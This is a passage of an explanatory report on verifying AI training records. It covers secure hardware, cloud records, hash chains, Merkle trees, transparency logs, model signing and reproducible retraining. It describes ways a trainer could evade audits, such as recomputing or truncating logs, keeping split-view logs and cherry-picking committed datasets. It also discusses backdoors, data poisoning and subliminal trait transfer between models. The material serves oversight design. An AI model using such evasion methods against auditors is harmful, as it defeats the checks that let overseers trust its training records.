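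EMA does not accept a central server as independent if the sponsor has sole control of it, or if the contractor running it is not independent of the sponsor. Even when an independent contractor stores the data, the sponsor may not pass the copy on to the clinic, because the sponsor would briefly have sole control of that copy. EMA accepts technical substitutes that prevent sole control, such as an independent tamper-proof ledger, if the sponsor justifies and documents them.

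A trainer could likewise send copies or hashes of its records to an outsider during the run. But the clinical rule also depends on the clinic taking the measurement and making the first entry. If the sponsor later changes the figure, it will no longer match the clinic's copy. In AI training, the trainer creates both the original entry and the stored copy, so an outside copy would reveal a later change but not an entry that was false from the start.

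### When the trainer owns the whole platform

SLSA covers a milder version of this situation, in which some developers connect their own machines to a hosted build platform and it is unclear which level the result deserves. SLSA's specification applies its security requirements to whichever systems supply the contents of the provenance statement. If the developer's machine writes the statement, that machine has to meet all of the requirements and the hosted platform is irrelevant. A trainer with its own cluster usually owns the logging software and the signing keys too, so the requirements would fall entirely on equipment the trainer controls.

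Such a trainer still has good reasons to separate the recorder from the people who run the training. A logging service that research staff cannot alter protects the company against intruders and against an engineer who wants to hide a mistake. The separation is particularly useful in reinforcement learning, where models may write and run code as part of their tasks. This unreviewed code runs on the training system, much as an outsider's code ran inside TanStack's release build, and should not be able to reach the logs or the keys.

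None of this constrains the trainer as an organisation, because its managers can order changes to the logging service. Level 3 protects a platform against the customers who run builds on it, but here the trainer is the customer and also owns the platform. An outside party has to control some part of the recording for it to bind the trainer. The main candidates are the chip maker, the company that rents out the chips, and the auditor.

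### Hardware that signs for the software it runs

A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software, including software run by the machine's owner. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to one the manufacturer built into the chip. A verifier can compare this hash with the hash of the training program it approved. If the trainer has altered the program to skip some log entries, the hashes differ. Even a trainer that owns the machine cannot use the chip's key to sign the hash of a program that isn't running.

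*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a simple relative of this scheme and a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the startup Mithril Security. AICert uses the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. It hashes the machine's basic software at startup, then ties the training procedure and data to the resulting weights.

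AICert was a proof of concept that worked only for fine-tuning with public data on rented machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited it. The article says the project had yet to address how to detect poisoned models and datasets. That statement is more reliable than the article's earlier claim that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning had introduced no backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input), because a poisoned dataset has as valid a hash as a clean one.

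In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) extended the approach from a single job to every stage from data preparation to deployment. All three work at Intel, whose processors provide the protected environment in their prototype. Before a stage begins, an Atlas program on the computing provider's system checks that the incoming data and models match expected hashes and that the machine is in the expected state. The stage then runs inside the protected environment while the program logs changes to the weights and settings. When the stage ends, the program signs a record of the inputs, outputs and operations, using a key generated inside that environment.

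Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back stage by stage. The records go into an append-only log. To check a model, the verification service first confirms that the expected parties signed the records and that the hashes match. It then examines the hardware's evidence about how each stage ran, and traces the model's history as far back as the verifier wants.

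Spoczynski and colleagues tried the prototype on two fine-tuning jobs, one with the language model BERT and the other with a model that ranks search results. Both models are small compared with those that regulators worry about. In preliminary tests, recording added less than 8% overhead to training, mostly from producing the records, and they left fuller measurements for later. They argued from the system's design that it is secure, but their evaluation did not include an attempt to break it.

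Atlas assumes that computing providers, model producers and distribution sites may be dishonest. It trusts verifiers, model users and the log's operators, who also keep the list of expected hashes. It assumes that the hardware and cryptography have no known flaws and that everyone keeps their keys secure. It excludes physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power consumption.

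Excluding physical attacks is fairly reasonable when the trainer rents its machines, since it never touches them. But if the trainer owns the building, the party under suspicion can open the machines at any time, so the exclusion leaves out one of the most important attacks.

The design is also harder to apply to large training runs. Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in these runs. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that support for attesting GPUs was a problem. They left the coordination of many protected machines in a single run to future work.

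Ansari (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and judges that trusted execution environments on AI chips still need research and development before regulators could rely on them. Citing earlier work, Ansari reports that the protected mode on GPUs did not yet cover several GPUs working together. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would, so newer chips may have removed this limit. Security is a more lasting worry, because researchers repeatedly found ways around the protections of SGX, an earlier Intel design. Ansari argues that the goal should be to make tampering evident, as in nuclear inspections, because nobody can promise that hardware will keep out a determined state.

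### Cloud providers as witnesses

Another gap in hardware attestation, which better chips would not close, is that it covers only the runs the trainer chooses to attest. A trainer could attest the run that produced the released model and say nothing about the abandoned branches, or about a second model that wrote some of the training data. If the trainer rents its computers, the company that owns them has a separate record of how much they were used.

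Cloud providers already collect this information for billing and to detect fraud. According to Ansari, it includes the type of chips, the hours of use, the connections between the chips, and the power and network capacity they consume. Suppose a trainer declares a 30-day run on 1,000 chips, or 720,000 chip-hours, but the provider billed it for 1.1 million over the same period. The verifier can then ask about the other 380,000, which may have gone to failed restarts, tests, or undeclared training.

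The provider can sometimes also tell what kind of work the chips were doing. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power and network use. Nobody has systematically tested how accurate they are when a customer disguises its work. A bill also doesn't show which texts went into the model or how the trainer rewarded it, so an auditor can use the provider's evidence to dispute a training record but not as a substitute for one.

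The verifier has to trust the provider to keep accurate records and not to side with a valuable customer. Several large cloud companies also train their own models or have invested in companies that do, so they may not be independent. EMA's test for contractors would be useful here. If a trainer spreads its work over several providers, each provider's records cover only part of it. If the trainer owns the data centre, there is no outside provider. Electricity meters can still show that a large cluster is busy, but Ansari notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation.

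### Equipment that the auditor controls

If a trainer has its own data centre, the auditor would have to supply the recorder, or at least control where the records go. Ansari reviews a proposal by Shavit in which special firmware on the AI chips would periodically save the weights and compute their hashes, which could go straight to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later examine the logs from a selection of chips. The trainer couldn't rewrite the hashes once they had left the data centre, but the verifier would have to trust the firmware and the chip that runs it.

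A more ambitious design, by Petrie and colleagues, puts an additional processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could count the computation and record hashes of the training data. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets or permanently disable itself. The designers were confident that some version is feasible but warned that strong physical security could take several years. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the design would slow the chip down. Other designs would tap only the network cables between machines, leaving the chips unchanged.

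All of these devices pose a risk to the trainer, because one that can read the traffic can also leak the weights. Petrie and colleagues therefore recommend open-source designs for the security processor, so that anyone can inspect its logic. Shavit suggests running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Both sides must still trust the manufacturer, and whoever transported and installed the device, to have supplied one that matches the published design.

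The auditor also has to know that there are no other chips, in the building or elsewhere, without a device attached. Inspectors can look for them, and Ansari considers physical inspection usable today, but it takes a lot of labour and inspectors cannot monitor a site continuously. Between visits, the auditor's device would run on the trainer's electricity and send data through the trainer's cables. If it stopped sending data for an hour, the auditor would face the same uncertainty as the SilkAir investigators, unless the two sides had agreed beforehand what the trainer must do after an interruption. They could agree, for instance, that the trainer must repeat the affected part of the run from the last checkpoint the device recorded.

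## Making later changes visible

An auditor may not open a training record until months after the run, and by then the trainer may have reasons to alter it. Suppose a trainer logged in March that it had used a collection of pirated books, and in October the publishers sue. Someone could delete that line in a moment, and an ordinary file would keep no trace of it. Cryptography can ensure that the altered copy no longer matches something an outsider already holds, although it cannot stop a person who controls the only copy from changing it.

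### Chaining the entries

The simplest method is a hash chain. The logging program computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{record}_i)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the chain starts from a fixed value $h_0$. Say the pirated books are in entry 40 of a log with 1,000 entries. If someone changes entry 40, $h_{40}$ changes, and so does every later hash up to $h_{1000}$. This last hash is 32 bytes long and depends on all the entries and their order, so a verifier who received it in March can recompute the chain in October and compare the two values.

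Ojewale and colleagues build their ledger for language models on such a chain. Small programs called emitters add an entry when, for example, the training software starts a fine-tuning run or saves a checkpoint. People add their decisions through a form with fields for the responsible person, the reason and the scope. Each entry includes a time, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset or deployment, so an auditor can find all the entries about one model and read them in order.

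They also published a small working version in Python that developers can attach to a popular fine-tuning library with a few lines of code. It records the settings, random seed and latest results, but reports progress at the end of each epoch (a full pass through the data) rather than at every step. A checking function recomputes the chain and reports where the first mismatch occurs. They call the overhead modest but give no measurements.

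Replaying the hash chain is not enough to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, although Ojewale and colleagues say it is. Anyone can run the hash function, so a trainer that removes entry 40 can recompute all the later hashes in seconds, and the altered chain will pass the check. Cutting the last 200 entries from a trail of 1,000 is even easier, because the first 800 already form a valid chain. To detect such changes, the auditor needs a hash that was stored outside the trainer's control before the change. The design makes it optional to send hashes to an outside time-stamping service or public log, but this step is essential if the trainer is the party under suspicion. Signatures cannot replace it, because the trainer holds the keys.

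The hash chain also preserves false entries. If an engineer recorded pirated books as "licensed books" in March, the hashes will still match in October because the entry hasn't changed.

### Proving one step out of a million

A chain is inefficient for checking only a few entries. Suppose a trainer logs one million training steps and gives the verifier the last hash. To prove that the entry for step 400,000 is in the chain, the trainer must supply data from each of the 600,000 later steps so that the verifier can recompute the chain to its end. Even at 32 bytes a step, the data totals 19.2 megabytes.

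A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. For a log with eight entries, the program hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two hashes, then one, called the root. To give an inclusion proof for the third entry, the trainer supplies that entry and three hashes: the hash of the fourth entry, the hash covering the first two, and the hash covering the last four. The verifier hashes the third entry, then joins the result with each supplied hash in turn, hashing again each time. If the final hash equals the root that the trainer published earlier, the entry was in the log at that time.

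The number of entries does not have to be a power of two. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the root $M$ of a list of $n$ entries by splitting the list after the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest power of two smaller than $n$:

$$M(D_{0:n}) = H\big(M(D_{0:k}),\, M(D_{k:n})\big)$$

If a tree has only one entry, its root is that entry's hash. The scheme adds one byte to the front of each entry before hashing it, and a different byte to the front of each joined pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a hash from inside the tree as an entry.

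Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a log of one million steps needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The proof shows only that the entry is in the log. To check that the step happened as described, the verifier also needs the batch and a checkpoint to repeat the step from. For a large model, the checkpoint is much larger than the proof.

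A consistency proof shows that a log has changed only by having entries added to the end. Suppose the trainer publishes one root on Monday, when the log has four entries, and another on Friday, when it has eight. The trainer then supplies the hash covering the last four entries. The verifier combines this hash with Monday's root, and the result should be Friday's root. If the trainer altered the second entry on Wednesday, it cannot feasibly find a hash that produces Friday's root when combined with Monday's. For a log of one million entries, Laurie and colleagues' method needs at most 21 hashes, whatever the length of the earlier version.

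### Certificate Transparency

The largest working example of such logs protects web browsing. When a browser connects to a site, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that the site's key belongs to that address. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system in which authorities submit their certificates to public logs built on Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a set time. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

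Certificate authorities log their certificates because many browsers reject any certificate without proof that it is in at least two logs. A trainer has no such incentive to log every run, because a model works just as well if its run is left out. A regulator or cloud provider could refuse to host models without a logged history, but that would not expose an abandoned run, since nobody needs to host its model. If the trainer never logs such a run, every hash and proof in the log will still be valid.

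Public logs also help only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up websites, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had been testing its own systems. It submitted the certificates to public logs, and Cloudflare runs such logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. But Cloudflare learned of these twelve only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Outsiders reported them, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged the first two reports. Its alerts did not work for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and it had too many certificates to review by hand. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. A regulator that requires training logs would have to decide who should read them and what to look for.

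A mismatch in a log can result from an accident rather than fraud. In June 2021, Google's monitoring found that one bit had flipped in the hash of one entry in DigiCert's Yeti2022 log. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, explained that a repair would have required finding data to match the damaged hash, which is infeasible. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log, and attributed only one to a security compromise. Most of the others came from engineering faults. A training log would probably have similar accidents, so the trainer and verifier should agree beforehand how to respond. They could, for example, freeze the damaged log and start a new one that begins with an explanation of the failure.

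### Catching an operator who keeps two logs

A trainer that runs its own log can also cheat without altering an entry. It could keep two versions from the beginning, showing the regulator one that lists the pirated books and customers one that doesn't. Each version has its own roots and passes every inclusion and consistency proof. This is called a split view. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that it defeats their auditing methods, so users have to trust the log's operator unless they can compare what the operator has shown each of them.

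If only a regulator and two auditors read the log, they could send each other the latest root. Larger systems use witnesses. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a witness as an independent party that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking the consistency proof between them. An honest witness will therefore sign only one of two conflicting versions. Users accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

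The number of signatures users should require depends on how many witnesses might cheat. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and users require ten signatures. If four witnesses are dishonest and sign both versions, the operator has to divide the 11 honest ones between the two, so at most one version can reach ten. If five are dishonest, the operator could split the ten honest witnesses evenly, and the attack would succeed because each version would have ten signatures.

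One network already has 15 purpose-built witness devices, kept by trusted custodians. A single team, TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network, and transparency.dev says more independent operators would strengthen it. The witnesses need only the roots and proofs, and never check what the entries contain. This would suit a trainer with confidential data, but it also means that witnesses would sign the roots of a log full of invented entries.

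### Sigstore and signed models

Sigstore is a signing service used mainly for open-source software. A developer signs with a short-lived certificate tied to an existing identity, such as an email address, and the service records the signature in a public log called Rekor. *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore's announcement of a redesigned Rekor, says that the log returns an inclusion proof when it accepts an entry and that users should store this proof with the software. If users require the proof, anyone who steals a developer's identity to sign software has to leave an entry that the developer can find. The log gives no protection when a compromised release process signs malware, as TanStack's did.

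When Sigstore announced the new version, it said built-in witnessing would follow soon. The new log also doesn't store attestations, so users have to keep them themselves. If a trainer logged an attestation about its training data and then lost the attestation, the log would show that a signed statement had existed, but nobody could read the statement.

AI companies have adopted the same tools for finished models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing models published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the table that maps text to numbers. The signing program hashes all of them and signs the list of hashes. A user's program later recomputes the hashes and compares them with the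 list, so changing a single weight makes the check fail. For very large models, the program can hash parts of a file separately to save time.

According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The coalition, another industry group, recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between.

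These signatures still cover only the finished files. A company that trains one model on licensed books and another on pirated ones can sign both. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add fields for training data, hardware and other details, but a signer could enter false information in them.

The Coalition for Secure AI accepts this and relies on reputation. Users decide whose statements to trust, and stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. That gives a company with many customers a reason to be honest, but only if someone can discover its lies.

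### Access rights, sealed boxes and custody

Clinical trials and aviation built trust in their records mostly without this cryptography. The rules for clinical audit trails rely on restricted access, protected clocks and inspectors who can compare the entries with patients' medical files, and they don't require a hash chain. These measures work well against a nurse who makes a careless correction or a researcher who falsifies a value to improve the results. But an administrator with full control of the database could rewrite a value and its history together, and only the clinic's own copy or the patient's file would then reveal the change.

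A flight recorder's defences are mainly physical. Its casing protects the data from impact, fire and water, and after a crash investigators take it away and document who handles it. Forgery is a smaller worry, because few people could reach the recorder before investigators do, and fewer would know how to write convincing flight data. If an airline had sole access to a recorder for a month, investigators would have much less reason to trust its contents.

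A trainer alone holds its record throughout the run and often for years afterwards, so aviation-style custody would require an outsider to collect the record continually. Sending out a root hash every hour is much less demanding and makes later changes to anything already logged detectable. But hashes can't restore a deleted dataset, whereas a flight recorder's casing protects the data themselves. A training record needs protection from loss as well as alteration, so full copies must be kept where the trainer cannot erase them.

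### Committing before the run starts

A log can prove only that an entry existed by the time its root reached an outsider. If the trainer sends its first root after the run has finished, it has had months to invent a favorable record. The trainer would do better to commit to the data, the code and the starting weights before the first training step. A witness or an outside time-stamping service should supply the date, because the trainer's own clock is not good evidence.

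Medical researchers have a similar practice called trial registration. A team that measures ten outcomes might find that only one improved and then claim it was the main outcome all along. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials unless the researchers registered them publicly before enrolling the first patient. The entry names the main outcome, so readers can compare it with the one in the published paper.

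Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) made that comparison for 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology from 2008 in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*. Researchers had registered a clear main outcome before the trial ended for only 147 of them, and Mathieu and colleagues found no registration at all for 89. In 46 of those 147 trials (31%), the published main outcome differed from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the effect of the change in 23 of the 46, and 19 of those changes favoured a statistically significant result.

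Registration made these switches detectable but didn't prevent them, and journals published the papers anyway. Whoever receives a trainer's commitments would similarly have to check them against the trainer's later account. Some differences would be legitimate, since trainers change settings and data during a run for good reasons. Trainers could log each change and the reason for it before continuing, so that a verifier could concentrate on unlogged changes.

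Committing to a hash is also weaker than registering a trial, because a hash doesn't reveal the content behind it. The verifier can't tell from the hash whether the "starting weights" are already trained, and has to regenerate them from a random seed to find out. A trainer could also commit to a hundred different datasets and later reveal whichever one looks best. In a trial registry, a hundred entries for the same trial would be obvious. A public log could expose this too if every commitment had to include the trainer's name and the run it belonged to, because the verifier could then ask to see the other 99 datasets.

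## Checking a record by running the process again

A verifier who has the data, code and starting weights behind a trainer's commitments could in principle repeat the training and check whether it produces the same model. Software developers already check packages this way. Most packages take minutes or hours to rebuild, and an honest rebuild can match the original exactly. Retraining a large model costs far more, and the second run usually ends with different weights even if nobody has cheated.

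### How Debian checks a build

When Debian's servers build a package, they also write a .buildinfo file, which lists the exact versions of the compiler and other installed software, and the hashes of the output. To check the package, someone takes the same source code, installs the same versions from an archive, repeats the build on another computer and compares the two outputs bit by bit. The second computer should belong to someone independent, because if one party ran both builds, the same malware could infect both.

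When builds that nobody has tampered with differ, the cause is usually mundane, such as the timestamps and folder names that Debian's developers encountered early on. Some programs also include their source files in whatever order the disk lists them. Developers fix these problems by taking the date from the package's change log, replacing the folder's path with a standard one and sorting the file names.

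Debian has enforced reproducibility since 9 May 2026. Under the rule announced in *bits from the release team*, a new package cannot enter "testing", the collection that becomes the next stable version, if Debian's rebuild service cannot reproduce it. The rule also blocks updates that make a reproducible package in testing unreproducible. As worded, it does not apply to packages that were already in testing and had never been reproducible.

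Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, added that a maintainer who cannot fix a package can ask the release team for an exception and explain why. Few should need to, because the rebuild service was reproducing over 98% of packages on every supported type of processor when the rule took effect, according to Borisov in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. The figure was 24% in 2013.

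The 98% comes from the easier of two tests, in which the service behind Debian's rule recreates the original build conditions from the .buildinfo file. The Reproducible Builds project also runs a stress test, which looks for anything that could make a build differ. Gevers defends the easier test because users need to know whether anyone can reproduce the programs they actually run. A verifier of AI training has a similar need, so it would be fair for a training record to fix every detail of the environment, even those that shouldn't matter.

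### What a rebuild catches and what it misses

Rebuilding can catch an attack like the one on SolarWinds, discovered in December 2020. Whenever the company compiled its software, the attackers' implant swapped one source file for a malicious version and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to thousands of customers. A rebuild on a clean machine would have exposed the swap, provided the build was reproducible. Customers could not try this because the source was closed, so SolarWinds would have had to do it or give an auditor the code. Most AI developers likewise keep their training data private, so they would have to rerun the training themselves or give an auditor the data.

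Rebuilding would not have caught the backdoor in xz, a compression tool used in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 they hid malicious code in files that looked like test data, and added instructions to the released source archive to unpack the code during the build. On some systems the attacker could then have run commands through the remote-login service. Anyone who rebuilt xz from that archive would have produced an identical copy, including the backdoor. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second too long.

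Part of the attack was missing from the project's public code repository, so comparing the archive with the repository would have given a clue. But that comparison checks the source, which a rebuild takes as given. Replaying a training run has the same limit. The replay gives different weights if the trainer secretly added data, but if the poisoned examples are in the declared dataset, it reproduces the poisoned model, and somebody still has to find the examples.

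### Compilers that infect their successors

Even clean source code and a matching rebuild can mislead if the compiler is malicious. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose he changes a compiler to insert a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code will see this change, so he adds a second one, which detects when the compiler is compiling its own source and inserts both changes into the result. He compiles this version once and then deletes both changes from the source.

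The compiler's source is now clean, but the compiler people use is still infected. Whenever they use it to compile the clean source, they get another infected compiler. Every rebuild matches because everyone starts with the same infected program.

David A. Wheeler described a remedy in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler $T$ from an unrelated source. Let $s$ be the source code of the suspect compiler $A$, and let $X(s)$ be the program that results from compiling $s$ with compiler $X$. The test has two steps:

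$$B_1 = T(s), \qquad B_2 = B_1(s)$$

The bits of $B_1$ will differ from those of $A$, because $T$ translates code in its own way, but $B_1$ should behave as the source prescribes. When $B_1$ compiles the same source, its output, $B_2$, should therefore be exactly what an untampered $A$ would produce. If $A$ is untampered and compilation is deterministic, $B_2$ is identical to $A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's trick, the two differ, unless $T$ contains the same trick. $T$ can have other faults as long as they don't affect this compilation.

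### Models that help to train other models

AI developers often use one model to write training examples for the next, or to grade its answers. Like Thompson's compiler, such a model can pass on a flaw that appears nowhere in the code its developers wrote. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. A verifier who reran the second model's training from the stored lists would reproduce that model exactly, including its preference for owls, so the record would pass the check.

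Wheeler's remedy doesn't carry over well to AI training. Two correct compilers turn the same source code into programs that behave the same way, but two honest models asked for a thousand example answers will write different ones. If a verifier replaces the model that wrote the data, the successor trained on the new data will have different weights even if nothing was wrong with the original data-writing model. The verifier could compare how the two successors behave, but any difference may have many innocent causes.

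Using a second model is more useful for checking grades. An unrelated model can score the same stored rollouts without repeating the training, and people can then examine the rollouts where the two graders disagree most. This won't expose weaknesses that both graders share, and they are likely to share some if they learned from similar data. *Subliminal Learning* offers some support for using an unrelated model, since the owl preference generally did not pass between models built on different base models. The training record should link to the training record of each model that wrote data or gave grades.

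### Why honest training runs differ

A replay also runs into trouble with ordinary arithmetic. Computers store most of the numbers in training as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, but just above that it can represent only even numbers. If a program adds 1 to 16,777,216, the computer rounds the result back to 16,777,216. The order of the operations therefore matters:

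$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216 = 0$$

$$(16{,}777{,}216 - 16{,}777{,}216) + 1 = 1$$

The rounding errors in training are usually much smaller, but a training step includes an enormous number of additions. A GPU speeds up a long sum by dividing it among many small processors that work at the same time. In the fastest method, each processor adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The processors may finish in a different order the next time, so the total can differ in its last digits. This slightly changes the gradient, and therefore the weights that the next step starts from. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in effects this small produce meaningfully different models.

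Fixing the order of the arithmetic on one machine isn't enough, because the order also depends on how the trainer divides the work among machines. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-billion-weight model on four GPUs instead of two, with everything else unchanged, and some of its predictions differed even before training began. With a new 4-bit number format that makes training cheaper, the switch changed 18 times as many predictions as it did with the usual 16-bit format. A trainer that loses machines during a run and continues with fewer would therefore change the arithmetic partway through.

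*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further differences between types of hardware. Some chips calculate $a \times b + c$ with one rounding and others with two. Some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. The same random seed gives different random numbers on chips from different manufacturers, because each manufacturer supplies its own generator. The order of the training examples can also depend on how many machines share the work.

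A verifier who accepts weights that nearly match might also let through a run with some undeclared data, because small differences accumulate over a long run and the tolerance has to be wide enough for honest replays. Donaghy and colleagues point to research in which a few poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor. Comparing test scores isn't a good substitute either. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) shows that models trained on different types of GPU can have similar overall accuracy and still give very different predictions.

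### What it costs to make training deterministic

A trainer can force the additions into a fixed order, so that the same machines give the same result each time. This slows training, because some processors have to wait for others. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) measured the slowdown for a model with seven billion weights on eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Training slowed by 1.6% when the texts were 2,048 tokens (fragments of words) long, by 3.9% at 4,096 and by 8.2% at 8,192.

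Most of the slowdown came from calculating gradients for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported in *DASH* that a widely used program for this calculation lost up to 37.9% of its speed in deterministic mode. They made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster by reordering the work. These figures are compatible with the smaller ones for whole training steps, because attention is only part of each step.

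Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found a harder problem with tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share the calculations for each layer and must add up their partial results. For large messages between GPUs in the same server, the fast method was not deterministic. The settings that gave repeatable results cut communication bandwidth by 64% or 89%. Communication takes up only part of a step, so they estimated that the better setting could add 6 to 10% to the total time. They proposed writing special software to avoid most of this loss.

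Their tests used eight GPUs, whereas Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384. Evidence from larger systems is encouraging but comes mostly from the companies that built them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its production model, describes deterministic software for training and use "with minimal performance overhead". In the attention calculation, for example, each processor writes to its own area of memory, and the software then adds the results in a fixed order. Rhyner and colleagues also cite an overhead of 2% for Nvidia's large-scale training software.

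Developers have their own reason to make training runs exactly repeatable. If two runs should match exactly, the first mismatch is strong evidence of a fault. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a tool at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that fingerprints intermediate results and finds the first point at which two runs differ. The tool has diagnosed more than twenty faults in production, including hardware errors that silently corrupted data, and has cut the time needed to find a fault from days to minutes. An auditor could use the same fingerprints, but only with access to the data, code and suitable hardware.

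### Replaying a run on other hardware

The hardware used for training may be hard to find a few years later. The deterministic mode in PyTorch, the most common training software, is guaranteed to give repeatable results only within one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) suggests what a .buildinfo file for AI would have to contain. It tested finished models rather than training, and most gave bit-identical results if the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work stayed the same, regardless of which individual card did the work.

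A trainer can avoid this dependence by making different kinds of hardware do the same arithmetic. Gensyn, a company that builds systems for decentralised AI, did this for Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Its software adds numbers in the same order and rounds them the same way on every machine. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the order of the training texts doesn't depend on the number of machines. Donaghy and colleagues report that anyone can use the published data, checkpoints and tools to repeat any step of pre-training on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple computer, and get exactly the same bits.

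Training Open-1B took 29.5 days on 48 H100s. The reproducible software was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than a well-optimised ordinary version, depending on the number of machines. Partly because of this slowdown, Gensyn trained the model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model received, and it does worse on standard tests. A company spending $100 million on a run would be unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown.

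Donaghy and colleagues claim that the audit guarantees that Gensyn trained the model exactly as declared. The audit can rule out undisclosed data if people check all the steps, but everyone who uses the supplied tools also relies on Gensyn's library for the arithmetic. A flaw in that library could appear in both the original run and every replay, much as an infected compiler reproduces itself. An independently written version of the library would be a useful check. This is one place where Wheeler's idea applies, because each operation has an exact right answer.

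Rhyner and colleagues made the order of additions irrelevant by avoiding rounding. Numbers in the 4-bit format have so few digits that their products usually add up exactly within the 24 binary digits of a 32-bit number. For each result, their program checks whether the sum is certain to be exact and, if not, uses a slower exact method. In a test of 200 training steps, an AMD GPU and an Nvidia GPU produced identical weights. On AMD GPUs, steps with larger inputs took 12 to 61% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training. This slowdown is much smaller than that of Gensyn's method, but 200 steps is a tiny part of a full run, and the method depends on the 4-bit format.

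A verifier could instead imitate the trainer's hardware and leave the training software unchanged. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how several generations of Nvidia GPUs round and order their additions. Their program can repeat a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. This doesn't slow the trainer down, but the verifier has to redo the work on a much slower machine. *Hawkeye* covers only matrix multiplication, so other causes of differences between runs remain.

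### The price of a second run

Even a deterministic run is expensive to repeat. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a run like that of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024. A verifier with similar hardware would pay roughly as much again for a complete replay. Debian can rebuild every package and repeat the test after each update, but few regulators could afford to repeat even one large training run.

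They would also need thousands of suitable GPUs for weeks or months. The trainer has them, but a replay on its own cluster would lack the independence that makes a rebuild valuable. A rented cluster would be better, although the trainer would then have to trust the cloud provider with its data and weights. The replay would also have to repeat every change that engineers made during the run, at the same step.

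Complete replay is more realistic for smaller jobs. A bank that fine-tunes an existing model on a few thousand customer-service transcripts might be able to repeat the whole job in an afternoon. The auditor could then confirm that the declared transcripts and settings produced the bank's version. The base model would be an input to this replay, as a compiler is to a software build, so a match would not show how the base model was trained.

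### Reinforcement learning and the outside world

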